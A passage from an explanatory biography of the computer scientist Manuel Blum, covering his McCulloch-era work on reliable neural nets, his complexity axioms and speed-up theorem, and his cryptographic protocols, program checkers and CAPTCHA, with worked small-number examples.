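# Manuel Blum: a professional biography

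## MIT: reliable neural nets under McCulloch and a theory of complexity under Minsky

Manuel Blum (born in Caracas, Venezuela, on 26 April 1938) is a theoretical computer scientist who helped found computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resource a computation needs. He won the 1995 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He has also worked on cryptographic protocols, methods for checking programs, the CAPTCHA test that websites use to tell people from bots, and a formal model of consciousness that he developed with his wife, the mathematician Lenore Blum.

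He earned all his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): a bachelor's and a master's in electrical engineering in 1959 and 1961, and a doctorate in mathematics in 1964, according to the University of Waterloo's *Manuel Blum*. After a few years as an assistant professor of mathematics at MIT, he moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968 and stayed for more than three decades. He then joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, in 2000 according to USENIX's *Manuel Blum* and in 2001 according to the speaker biography for Horvitz and Blum's *Fireside Chat with Manuel Blum*. He is now an emeritus professor at both Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

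### Why he wanted to understand the brain

Blum traces his career to advice from his father. In MIT Technology Review's *How this Turing Award–winning researcher became a legendary academic advisor*, he recalls that his second-grade teacher warned his mother that he might finish high school but might not get to college. When he asked his father how he could become smarter, his father told him to find out how brains work.

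The teacher's doubts probably had to do with language. Blum's parents, Jews from Romania, spoke German at home but switched to Spanish when they moved to the Bronx during the war. They then sent him to a school that taught in English. For a while he could follow neither Spanish nor English, but he noticed that he could still think.

Accounts differ on when Blum came to the United States. MIT Technology Review dates the family's move to the Bronx to 1942, while the biography for Horvitz and Blum's conversation puts his arrival in the mid-1950s, when he came to study at MIT. Both dates can be right. Manuel and Lenore Blum met as children in Venezuela, so his family probably went back there after some years in New York, and he later returned to the United States for university. Neither account mentions the family's return to Venezuela.

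Blum chose electrical engineering at MIT with robotics in mind, as he told the mathematician Piergiorgio Odifreddi (2017) in an interview for *La Repubblica*. He also took a course on Freud's collected works because he expected psychoanalysis to explain the brain, but it did not. The professor saw that he was dissatisfied and sent him to Warren McCulloch, an MIT neurophysiologist known as the anti-Freud. Blum told Odifreddi that the label fit because McCulloch's model of a nerve net can be used to predict the net's future states but not to recover its past ones, while Freud's method works in the opposite direction. Blum read some of McCulloch's papers, proved a couple of theorems in mathematical biophysics, and got a place in the laboratory.

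Blum could not study consciousness at MIT. When he told McCulloch and his collaborator, the logician Walter Pitts, that he wanted to, they answered that it was "verboten", according to World Science Festival's *Manuel Blum*. Many other scientists also thought subjective experience unfit for scientific inquiry, and they had few instruments for studying it; functional brain imaging arrived only around 1990. In his Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture *Can a Machine be Conscious?*, Blum described the subject as impermissible until the 1980s. He returned to it decades after his time at MIT.

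### Reliable nets from unreliable neurons

The laboratory's basic object was the formal neuron, a simplified nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts had introduced in 1943. In later versions, a formal neuron adds up the signals that reach it, counting excitation as positive and inhibition as negative, and fires if the sum reaches its threshold. In the 1943 version, a single inhibitory signal prevented firing. Because it either fires or stays silent, a formal neuron computes a yes-or-no function of its inputs. For example, if it has two inputs, A and B, each of strength one, it computes "A and B" with a threshold of 2 and "A or B" with a threshold of 1.

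McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of these cells correspond exactly to the expressions of a certain system of logic. In his 1977 *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas*, Blum drew attention to the role of inhibition. When McCulloch and Pitts wrote, neurophysiologists had no evidence of inhibition in the cortex, though they later found it. The mathematics required it because, if every signal excites, an extra signal can never stop a cell from firing, and a net of such cells cannot compute a function like "A but not B". Blum also recorded McCulloch's view that a brain's intelligence lies more in its circuitry than in its cells.

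If so, the circuitry has to cope with faulty cells. A neuron's threshold drifts, its signals vary in strength, and some of its connections go astray. The mathematician John von Neumann had asked in the early 1950s how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, and he disliked his own answer. According to McCulloch's *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, if each two-input neuron erred once in 200 times, von Neumann needed 5,000 neurons to compute a single function, plus two more ranks of 5,000 to clean up the signal, to bring errors down to one in a million. Von Neumann asked McCulloch to take up the question, and McCulloch worked on it alone for five years before Blum became the first of a dozen collaborators.

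Breathing was one example of the problem. Ether raises the thresholds of nerve cells, by about 200 per cent in the cortex and spinal cord under surgical anaesthesia, yet the patient keeps breathing. Each cell in the respiratory circuit must then respond to a different set of signals than before, while the circuit as a whole does the same job. Von Neumann called such nets logically stable under a common shift of threshold.

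McCulloch, in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise*, describes a net of three neurons with this property. Here is a set of connections that produces it:

- N1 adds A and B and has a threshold of 2. It fires only when both inputs do.
- N2 receives both inputs as inhibition, so its sum is −A−B, and its threshold is 0. It fires of its own accord unless at least one input silences it.
- N3, the output, computes N1 − 2·N2 and has a threshold of 1. It fires when N1 fires and N2 does not.

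The net computes "A and B". Now lower every threshold by one. N1 fires for either input, so it computes "A or B". N2 falls silent only if both inputs arrive together. N3 fires whenever N2 is silent, whatever N1 does. All three neurons have changed their function, and the output is the same as before (1 means that a neuron fires):

| A, B | N1, N2 before | Output before | N1, N2 after | Output after |
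|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Read from right to left, the table shows that the net still works when the thresholds rise, as they do under ether. It has no further margin, though, and if the thresholds fall by one more step, all three neurons fire constantly.

McCulloch credits Blum with the general solution, for neurons with any number of inputs. The solution makes the extra assumption that one incoming fibre can block the signal in another before that signal reaches the nerve cell. McCulloch called this the interaction of afferents. It allows a threshold neuron with two inputs to compute all 16 possible yes-or-no functions, including "A or B, but not both", instead of the 14 it can compute without interaction.

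Blum used the same assumption to prove that a net can compute any function of any finite number of inputs with the neuron's threshold held at a small value such as 0 or 1. Keeping the threshold small limits drift, which is roughly proportional to it. A 5 per cent drift shifts a threshold of 100 by five signals, but a threshold of 1 by only a twentieth of a signal.

Blum's master's thesis dealt with a harder case, in which thresholds, signals and connections vary at random within limits, independently for each neuron. The solution is to prevent possible errors from coinciding. Suppose that three neurons all compute the same function and feed an output neuron that fires when at least two of them do. If the designer can ensure that only one of the three can err on any given pattern of inputs, the output is always right. McCulloch used the term "don't-care conditions" for cases like this, where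 it doesn't matter whether the unreliable neuron fires.

Eugene Prange found a way to distribute as many tolerable errors as possible over a net of N neurons with N inputs each, all feeding one output neuron. Blum calculated how many there are for the hardest functions to compute, those that require firing on exactly half of all input patterns. The fraction of patterns on which a neuron may err grows quickly with N, though McCulloch's two papers give slightly different figures. For 40 inputs, he gives 80 per cent in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* and 85 per cent in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*. For 100 inputs, he gives 90 and 92 per cent respectively for the first rank of neurons, and 98 per cent in both papers for the output neuron. Blum's equations are exact only when N is a perfect square, which might explain the discrepancy for 40 inputs but not the one for 100. A richly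 connected net of this kind can compute without error even though each of its neurons may err on most patterns.

It cannot cope with a dying neuron, which may fire in long bursts unrelated to its inputs, because no designer can confine such a neuron's errors to harmless patterns. Leo Verbeek, Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan, also members of the group, worked on that problem. In *Neuronal Nets*, Cowan later assessed the whole line of research without much enthusiasm. He pointed out that the errors in the don't-care nets were not truly random, since the theory assumed that they occurred only for some sets of inputs. He thought that the group's elaborate units made more sense as sets of simple cells than as single neurons. He had also come to believe that a nervous system's main difficulty is ambiguity in what it perceives, perhaps along with faulty connections, much more than fluctuation in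 the firing of its cells. He still considered the work basic to the theory of how neuronal nets function.

### From nerve nets to computable functions

In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts showed that a net of formal neurons, given a tape for memory, can compute any number that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Mathematicians use it to define computable functions, whose values some program can work out given unlimited time and memory. In graduate school, Blum turned to the study of these functions, then called recursive function theory. According to the biography for Horvitz and Blum's conversation, he took up logic and recursion theory for what they could teach him about brains and thinking.

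He found his adviser in the same laboratory. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, often dropped by to show McCulloch his new machines and talk over mathematical problems. Minsky was then writing a book on what finite and infinite machines can compute, and Blum still remembered one of its exercises when he spoke to Odifreddi: design a machine that reproduces itself. (Build one that can construct any machine from a description, then feed it its own.)

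A theory of all programs has to begin by listing them, and some lists are unsuitable. Another MIT mathematician, Hartley Rogers, had worked out in the 1950s which ones are acceptable. A list is acceptable if a program can translate back and forth between it and a standard one, such as a list of all Turing machines. Blum's theory starts from a list of this kind.

### Two axioms for cost

Recursive function theory distinguishes what programs can compute from what they cannot, without considering how long they take. Blum's 1964 thesis, *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions*, which he published in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1967, extended the theory to the resources a computation uses. This was difficult because the amount seems to depend on the machine and on whether one counts steps or memory. A computation that takes a thousand steps on one computer may take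 ten on another. Blum asked what conditions any sensible measure of resource use must satisfy, and found that two were enough to build a theory on.

Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write Φᵢ(n) for the cost of running program i on input n. Blum's axioms are:

1. Φᵢ(n) has a value exactly when program i halts on input n.
2. Some program can decide, for any i, n and m, whether Φᵢ(n) = m.

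Running time meets both conditions. One can find out whether a program halts after exactly 50 steps by running it for 50 steps. Memory also meets them if memory use is left undefined for a program that loops forever in a fixed amount of memory.

The axioms rule out some measures, though they look almost too weak to exclude any. Hartmanis and Hopcroft give examples in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, the 1971 survey from which much of the field learned the theory. A measure that is zero for every program on every input breaks the first axiom, because it assigns a value even when a program never halts. A measure that is zero when the program halts and undefined otherwise satisfies the first axiom but breaks the second. Anyone who could decide whether its value is zero could decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Turing had proved that no program can do that.

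Blum used the two axioms to prove results that hold for every complexity measure. For any computable limit, there is a function with only the values 0 and 1 such that every program computing it exceeds the limit on all but finitely many inputs. Problems with yes-or-no answers can therefore be arbitrarily hard. Blum also proved that any two measures bound each other, because a computable function converts a program's complexity in one measure into an upper limit on its complexity in the other. Hartmanis and Hopcroft warn against drawing strong practical conclusions from this result, since the converting function may be astronomically large.

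### The speed-up theorem

Blum proved that some functions have no best program, so the difficulty of a function cannot in general be defined as the resources its best program uses. His speed-up theorem states that for any complexity measure Φ and any computable function r, there is a computable function f such that for every program i that computes f, some other program j also computes f, and Φᵢ(n) ≥ r(Φⱼ(n)) for all but finitely many inputs n.

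Suppose the measure is running time and r(m) is 2ᵐ. Then for any program that computes f, another computes f in at most log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs, where T is the number of steps the first program takes on the same input. If the first takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on one of these inputs, the second takes at most 1,000. The second program can be sped up in the same way, by a third that takes fewer than ten steps if both speed-ups apply to that input, and this can be repeated without end.

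Hartmanis and Hopcroft give a proof that such a function exists which is easier to follow than Blum's original. It uses memory as the measure and a sequence h that grows very fast: h(1) is 1, and each later term is r of the previous term, plus one. For r(m) = 2ᵐ the sequence runs 1, 3, 9, 513, and then 2⁵¹³ + 1. Program i has a limit of h(n − i) memory cells on input n, so programs further down the list have much tighter limits. The proof defines f by going through the inputs in order. At each input n, it finds the first program numbered below n that finishes under its limit and is still on the list, gives f a different value from that program's answer, and strikes the program off. Any program i that computes f must therefore use at least h(n − i) cells on all but finitely many inputs, because otherwise it would have been struck off at some point.

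The obvious way to compute f is to simulate the listed programs, and the earliest ones need the most cells because their limits are the loosest. But each program leaves the list at most once, so after some point the first k programs no longer affect f. A new program can therefore store the early values of f in a table, ignore those k programs afterward, and use only h(n − k) cells. If k is one larger than the number i of the program to beat, the saving is at least as large as r requires. A larger k gives a faster program but usually a longer table.

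The table is also why no general method can find the faster program. The table's required length depends on which of the first k programs will ever leave the list, and no procedure can determine that in advance. Peter van Emde Boas (1975) recounts in *Ten Years of Speedup* that Blum's 1967 paper correctly proved a slightly different result: for large enough r, no program can print a list of programs for f that includes, for every program that computes f, a sufficiently faster one. (Running the whole list in parallel would give a program for f about as fast as any entry on it, so no entry could beat that program by the required margin.) Blum wrote that this ruled out a method for finding the faster program, which does not follow. He admitted the mistake and gave a valid proof in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (1971).

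The theorem shows that a function Blum built for the purpose has an endless supply of faster programs, but it does not imply that every problem does. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that in any measure many other functions have programs that nobody can improve beyond a certain factor. Van Emde Boas gives the example of the standard sorting methods, which take time proportional to x log x for x items and are optimal up to such a factor. The theorem also does not guarantee a speedup on the inputs that people actually have. It guarantees one on all but finitely many inputs, so a program may pull ahead only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make it useless. Storing a fuller table makes the advantage start earlier, but then the size of the program becomes unpredictable.

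The theorem's importance is theoretical but considerable. Hartmanis and Hopcroft imagine two computers, one extremely fast and the other performing one operation every hundred years. If r is large enough, then for the resulting function f, every program on the fast machine takes longer than some program on the slow one once the inputs are large enough. Better hardware does not help with such a function, and "the complexity of f" has no meaning. Complexity theorists responded by classifying functions by the limits within which some program can compute them.

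Blum's second paper of 1967, *On the Size of Machines*, dealt with the length of programs instead of the resources needed to run them. If a programming language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, its programs always halt, and it can still compute nearly every function that anyone uses. But Blum's results imply that, for any computable margin, there is some function whose shortest program in the restricted language is longer than an ordinary program for it by at least that margin.

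### What was new in the thesis

Others had studied computational complexity mathematically before Blum. Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft credit Michael Rabin with the first attempt at axioms, in 1959 and 1960, and note his influence on Blum. Hartmanis and Richard Stearns made the first systematic study of a particular measure, the running time of Turing machines, in papers of 1964 and 1965, and gave computational complexity its name. Some of Blum's theorems generalise theirs. Blum contributed the pair of axioms, showed how much follows from them, and proved the speed-up theorem, which had no counterpart in the earlier work. Helm and Young, in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, date the growing use of pure recursion theory in complexity research from his two papers of 1967.

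Writers often group the gap theorem with Blum's results, but Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin discovered it, independently of each other. For any computable function g, however large, there is a resource limit t such that raising it from t(n) to g(t(n)) makes no additional functions computable within the limit. The theorem holds for every complexity measure that satisfies Blum's axioms.

Researchers no longer use the axioms routinely. The first reason given by the blog Computational Complexity (2004) was that time and space are the only truly interesting measures that satisfy them, and researchers can study those two directly. P versus NP, which Stephen Cook posed in 1971, is a question about time. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Blum's theorems hold for every measure, so they cannot settle a question about time alone.

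## Berkeley: cryptography, program checking and the Turing Award

Blum joined Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science in 1968. His thesis had covered all computable functions, but at Berkeley he worked on particular problems. Around 1980 he began using hard problems to protect people from cheats, who could succeed only by finishing a computation that would take centuries.

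### Medians and learning from examples

Blum, Robert Floyd, Vaughan Pratt, Ronald Rivest and Robert Tarjan studied selection, the problem of finding the i-th smallest of n unordered numbers, such as the median. Sorting the numbers solves it, but takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n. *Two Papers on the Selection Problem* (1973) proved that a fixed multiple of n is enough, a result the five researchers called surprising.

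They traced interest in the problem to sport. In 1883 Lewis Carroll complained that knockout tournaments often give second prize to the wrong player, because anyone who lost only to the champion might be the second best.

The algorithm works by throwing numbers away:

1. Split the numbers into columns of 21, sort each column and note its median.
2. Use the same algorithm to find m, the median of these medians.
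3. Compare m with the other numbers to find its rank. If the rank is i, stop. If it is too high, discard m and everything larger; if it is too low, discard m and everything smaller. Then start again with what is left.

In half of the columns, the median and the ten numbers below it are no larger than m. So at least 11 in every 42 numbers are no larger than m, and by the same reasoning at least as many are no smaller. Each round removes more than a quarter of the list, so the number of comparisons per round falls quickly and the total stays below 19.4n. A more elaborate version needs at most 5.4305n comparisons. In 1976 Arnold Schönhage, Michael Paterson and Nicholas Pippenger reduced the number needed to find the median to about 3n.

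Blum also worked with his wife, Lenore Blum, who taught at Mills College in Oakland. She founded the first computer science department at an American women's college, according to MIT Technology Review. Their 1975 paper, *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference*, examines how a machine can work out a rule from examples. The machine receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), ... and after each one outputs a guess at a program that computes f. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one correct program, even if it never signals that it has done so.

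The Blums proved that two kinds of function can each be learnable even though no single machine can learn all functions of both kinds. Functions of the first kind are zero from some point on, and a machine can learn them by always guessing that the remaining values are zero. Functions of the second kind have as their first value, f(0), the number of a program that computes f, so a machine can read off the answer. The proof implies that there is no best learning machine, much as some functions have no best program.

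### Flipping a coin by telephone

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had proposed in 1976 to base secret communication on problems that are hard to solve. Blum applied the idea to people who distrust each other. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a newly divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and must decide by telephone who keeps the car. If Alice calls heads, and Bob tosses a coin and reports tails, she cannot tell whether he is lying.

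They need a commitment, a cryptographic step that fixes a choice while keeping it hidden until its maker reveals it. MIT Technology Review compares it to handing over a locked box and keeping the key. Blum built his box out of arithmetic modulo n, in which only the remainder after division by n counts. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. Alice multiplies two secret primes, 7 and 11, and sends Bob the product, n = 77.
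2. Bob picks a random number, say x = 2, and sends Alice its square, 4.
3. Alice guesses whether x has the sign +1 or −1.
4. Bob reveals x. Alice checks that its square is 4 and works out its sign. If she guessed right, she gets the car.

(Blum's paper gives Alice and Bob the opposite roles and uses primes of 80 digits.)

The sign is the Jacobi symbol, which is +1 or −1 for every number that has no factor in common with n. Anyone can compute it quickly without knowing the factors of n. The sign of 2 is −1 if n leaves a remainder of 3 or 5 when divided by 8. Since 77 leaves 5, the sign of 2 is −1 when n is 77. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so 9, which is 3 × 3, has the sign +1.

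Four numbers have the square 4 modulo 77: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The signs of 2 and 75 are −1, and those of 9 and 68 are +1. Alice knows the factors of 77, so she can work out all four, but Bob was equally likely to have started from any of them. She can only guess, however powerful her computer is.

If Alice guesses −1, Bob has lost and would like to claim that he picked 9. But he would first have to find 9, which would let him factor 77, because 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11. The same is true for numbers of any size. If x and y have the same square modulo n, then n divides (x − y)(x + y). If y is neither x nor −x modulo n, then n divides neither bracket, so each bracket is divisible by one of n's two prime factors. The greatest common divisor of x − y and n is then one of those primes, and a computer can find it almost instantly. Bob can easily switch from 2 to 75, which is −2 modulo 77, but that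 doesn't change the sign.

Alice could try to cheat by choosing the wrong kind of n. Her primes must both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do, or the signs may not split evenly. With 5 and 13, n is 65, and the four square roots of 4 are 2, 28, 37 and 63, which all have the sign +1, so Alice would win every time. Blum therefore included a test in which Alice sends Bob 80 squares, he replies with 80 random signs, and she has to return a square root of each with the sign he asked for. If every square has roots of only one sign, her chance of passing is one in 2⁸⁰.

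Blum also considered a simpler scheme, in which Bob sends the value of a one-way function of x (easy to compute, hard to reverse) and Alice guesses whether x is even or odd. But a function can be hard to reverse and still reveal whether x is even, and Blum pointed out that functions which hide every such property might not exist. Squaring avoids this problem because what Alice knows is consistent with both signs.

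The arithmetic does not stop Bob from hanging up when he sees that he has lost. Blum's solution was to have the parties sign their messages and let a judge, whom he pictured as a computer, make them finish. He set a five-year limit for going to court because he did not expect the factors of n to stay secret for longer.

Between the guess and the reveal, Bob knows how the coin fell and Alice does not. By flipping many coins, she can therefore make him use a random number that he cannot choose and she cannot see. Blum listed applications to certified mail, the exchange of secrets and "mental poker", played at a distance without cards. *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping* credits him with introducing the problem and describes coin flipping as a main motivation for a popular model of protocol design in which all parties start from a shared random string.

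### Random bits that nobody can predict

Blum's protocol requires both parties to have a source of random numbers. In practice, computers usually stretch a short random seed into a long sequence by calculation. Such a sequence can look random and still be easy to predict. The decimal digits of 1/503, for example, repeat only after 502 places and include every pair of digits. But Blum, Blum and Shub (1986), in *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, showed that six consecutive digits, such as 433399, are enough to recover 503 and therefore the rest of the sequence.

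In *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, Blum and Micali (1984) set a stricter standard. They imagined someone betting on a coin already spinning in the air. He still wins half the time if he has a pocket calculator, but he might win 51 per cent of the time with a camera and a very powerful computer. Whether an event is random thus depends on the computing resources of the person trying to predict it.

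A sequence passes their next-bit test if no feasible computation can use its first bits to predict the next one noticeably better than a coin toss would. A computation is feasible if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Andrew Yao then proved that a sequence that passes this one test passes every feasible statistical test.

Blum and his student Silvio Micali based their generator on the discrete logarithm problem. It uses a prime p and a number g whose powers modulo p run through all the numbers from 1 to p − 1. For p = 11 and g = 2, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Computing gˣ modulo p is easy, but for a large p nobody knows a fast way to recover x from the result. The generator starts from a secret x, repeatedly replaces it with gˣ modulo p, and keeps a list of the numbers. It then goes through the list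 backwards and outputs 1 for each number in the lower half of the range and 0 for each in the upper half. The order matters because later numbers in the list are easy to compute from earlier ones, but not the other way round.

Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could predict these bits could also compute discrete logarithms. Suppose a predictor can tell from y = gˣ whether x is in the lower half, and take y = 9 in the example above. A quick test shows that 9 is a square modulo 11, so x is even and its last binary digit is 0. The square roots of 9 are 8 and 3, and one of them has the exponent x/2, which lies in the lower half. The predictor identifies this root as 8. Since 8 is not a square, the next digit is 1. Dividing by g gives 4, whose roots are 2 and 9, and the predictor identifies 2 as the one with the exponent in the lower half. Since 2 is not a square either, the next digit is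 1, and dividing by g leaves 1, which ends the search. In binary, x is 110, or 6, and 2⁶ is 9 modulo 11.

A predictor that is right only slightly more than half the time is also enough, because one can ask it the same question in many random forms, by multiplying by random powers of g, and take the majority answer.

The proof assumes that, for any polynomial Q, the size of the smallest circuit that computes discrete logarithms for at least a fraction 1/Q(n) of all n-bit primes grows faster than any polynomial in n. Blum and Micali chose circuits over ordinary programs because an adversary might build a special device after learning how long the seed is.

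The generator that Blum designed with Lenore Blum and Michael Shub of IBM grew out of the coin-flipping protocol. It uses the same kind of n and starts from a square. It repeatedly squares the number modulo n and outputs the last binary digit each time (0 for even, 1 for odd). For n = 77 and a starting value of 4, the numbers cycle through 4, 16, 25 and 9, giving the bits 0, 0, 1 and 1. With primes of realistic size, the cycle is usually far too long for anyone to reach its end.

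The number before 4 shows why the bits are hard to predict. It must be one of the four square roots of 4 and also a square itself. The sign −1 rules out 2 and 75, which leaves 9 and 68. One is odd and the other even, so guessing the previous bit amounts to telling which of the two is a square. The answer is 9, the square of 25. Someone who knows the factors of n can find this out quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to do it without them.

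Blum and colleagues assumed that this problem, called quadratic residuosity, is hard. Given n, a product of two primes of equal length, the task is to tell squares from non-squares among the numbers with the sign +1. They assumed that for any polynomial-time procedure, any fraction δ between 0 and 1, and any positive whole number t, once the length k of n is large enough, the procedure errs on more than a fraction 1/kᵗ of those numbers for all but a fraction δ of the possible n. From this they proved that no polynomial-time procedure can predict the generator's bits noticeably better than chance.

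Their assumption may be stronger than assuming that factoring is hard, since factoring n solves the residuosity problem but nobody has shown the converse. Later proofs based the generator's security on the hardness of factoring alone, as do the Stanford lecture notes *The Blum-Micali Generator*.

Anyone who knows the factors can also run the generator backwards. Blum and Shafi Goldwasser used this in 1984 to build an encryption system. The sender combines a message with the generator's bits and attaches the last number in the sequence. Only someone who knows the factors can work back from that number to the bits.

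### The factoring assumption in 2026

In 1981 Blum assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers working in parallel could not factor a product of two 80-digit primes within five years, except in a negligible fraction of cases. Researchers factored RSA-160, a 160-digit challenge number of this type, in 2003.

The public record for factoring such challenge numbers reached 896 bits, or about 270 digits, in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

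These factorisations rule out particular sizes of n, but they do not refute the assumption, which concerns how fast the work grows as n gets longer. Users can still choose larger primes. However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. Such a machine would let Bob cheat at coin flipping and would break both generators, even if users chose moderately larger primes. Alice still could not do better than guess.

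### Programs that check their work

Blum's other main project at Berkeley dealt with software errors. Proving a large program correct is very hard, and ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried. Blum and Kannan proposed program checkers in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A checker tests whether a program's answer on a given input is right, without proving the whole program correct.

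Their best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one is enough to turn it into the other. The encyclopedia article *Graph isomorphism problem* credits Blum and Sampath Kannan with a checker for programs meant to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic.

If the program reports that graphs G and H are isomorphic, the checker runs it on further inputs to match the points of G with those of H one at a time, then checks whether the lines correspond. If they do, the answer is certainly right. If the program cannot produce a matching, its answers are inconsistent.

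If the program reports that G and H are not isomorphic, there is no matching to check. The checker then tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph, and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program returns yes when the coin chose G and no when it chose H. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so the program's answer fails to match the coin toss at least half the time. The probability that twenty tests all miss the error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

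Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson had already used this test in an interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a sceptical verifier that a claim is true. Blum and Kannan replaced the prover with the untrusted program.

If a program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer. If the answer on the current input is wrong, the checker reports a bug with high probability. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept the answer or report a bug. Acceptance therefore applies only to the current answer, and a bug report does not locate the mistake or supply the right answer. The checker could also contain errors. Blum and Kannan wanted checkers to run faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time spent calling the program being checked. This requirement keeps a programmer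 from writing the same program twice, perhaps with the same mistake.

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get reliable answers from some faulty programs for several numerical problems, including multiplication modulo a fixed number. To multiply a by b, the user chooses random numbers r and s, runs the program to compute r × s, r × (b − s), (a − r) × s and (a − r) × (b − s), and adds the results. Each pair of inputs is random when taken by itself, so if the program errs on 1 per cent of all inputs, all four answers are right at least 96 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common total makes an error very unlikely.

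In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum argued for building such checkers into everyday software to find bugs and make programs more reliable. They suggested preparing the random bits in advance for systems that have to respond immediately. Engineers at Raytheon adapted Blum's checkers to several practical applications and reported promising results.

### The Turing Award

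The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced on 20 October 1995 that Blum had won that year's Turing Award. Madden (1995), in *Turing Award*, forwarded the press release to the cypherpunks, a cryptography mailing list. ACM cited Blum for helping to found computational complexity theory and for "its applications to cryptography and program checking". AT&T contributed the $25,000 prize, and ACM scheduled the ceremony for February 1996 in Philadelphia.

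ACM saw the search for positive, practical consequences of the limits on all computing resources as the "single unifying theme" in his research. According to the release, secure business transactions, pseudo-random numbers and program checking are possible "precisely because all computational devices are resource bounded".

This fits the cryptography well. With unlimited computing power, Bob could factor n and change his choice, and anyone could predict a pseudo-random sequence by trying every seed. It fits program checking less well. The graph test would catch even a program with unlimited computing power, because no amount of computation reveals the result of the coin toss. The checker's own limits matter there, because with unlimited time it could work out the answer without the program.

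## Carnegie Mellon, CAPTCHA and the doctoral students

Blum moved from Berkeley to Carnegie Mellon in stages, so sources date the move to 1999, 2000 or 2001. He came as a visiting professor in 1999 and received the Bruce Nelson chair in the autumn of 2001, according to *Manuel Blum is Elected to Prestigious National Academy of Sciences* in Carnegie Mellon News. USENIX lists him on the Berkeley faculty until 2000. Lenore Blum became Distinguished Career Professor of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon in the autumn of 1999, according to Agnes Scott College.

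The university's president, Jared Cohon, said that the move capped a 20-year effort to recruit Blum. Blum said he moved for the quality of the department, the "friendly wooing" of its dean, James Morris, and the chance to live near his grandchildren and his son Avrim, who had taught computer science at the university since 1991. Lenore Blum also mentioned the grandchildren to Glazer (2020), in *An Accidental Activist*, and added that she had done Berkeley and wanted to try Pittsburgh.

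Both Blums resigned in 2018 in protest at what they described as sexism at Project Olympus, a centre Lenore Blum had founded to help researchers turn their work into companies. They said that after the centre's management structure changed, she faced sexist treatment as director and other women were shut out of its activities.

### Telling people from programs

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Free email services had a more serious problem with bots, which were signing up for thousands of accounts a minute.

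In *CAPTCHA* (2003), Luis von Ahn, Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford explain why websites need an automated test that people can pass and programs cannot. Von Ahn was Blum's doctoral student, and the four had introduced the idea in 2000. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer judges whether the other party is a machine, unlike in Turing's original test, where a person does. Yahoo adopted one of the group's designs, in which new users typed a distorted word.

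The search engine AltaVista already had a working test of this kind, and Moni Naor, another of Blum's former students, had described the basic idea in an unpublished manuscript of 1997. The 2003 paper added a formal definition. A test is a CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

1. At least a fraction α of people pass it with a probability greater than β.
2. Anyone who has a program that passes it with a probability greater than η can use that program to solve a hard AI problem.

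A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it to a given accuracy in a given time and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. The definition refers to current programs because nobody could prove that no possible program can pass a CAPTCHA, and if the brain is a kind of machine, at least one program already does.

Blum and Micali had tied the security of their random bits to the discrete logarithm, a problem widely believed to be hard. The CAPTCHA paper uses an AI problem in the same way.

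One of its tests, MATCHA, shows how such a proof works. The computer tosses a coin. On heads it shows a picture next to a distorted copy of the same picture, and on tails next to a distorted copy of a different one. The user has to decide whether the two match. A wrong answer fails the test, a correct "yes" passes it, and a correct "no" leads to another round.

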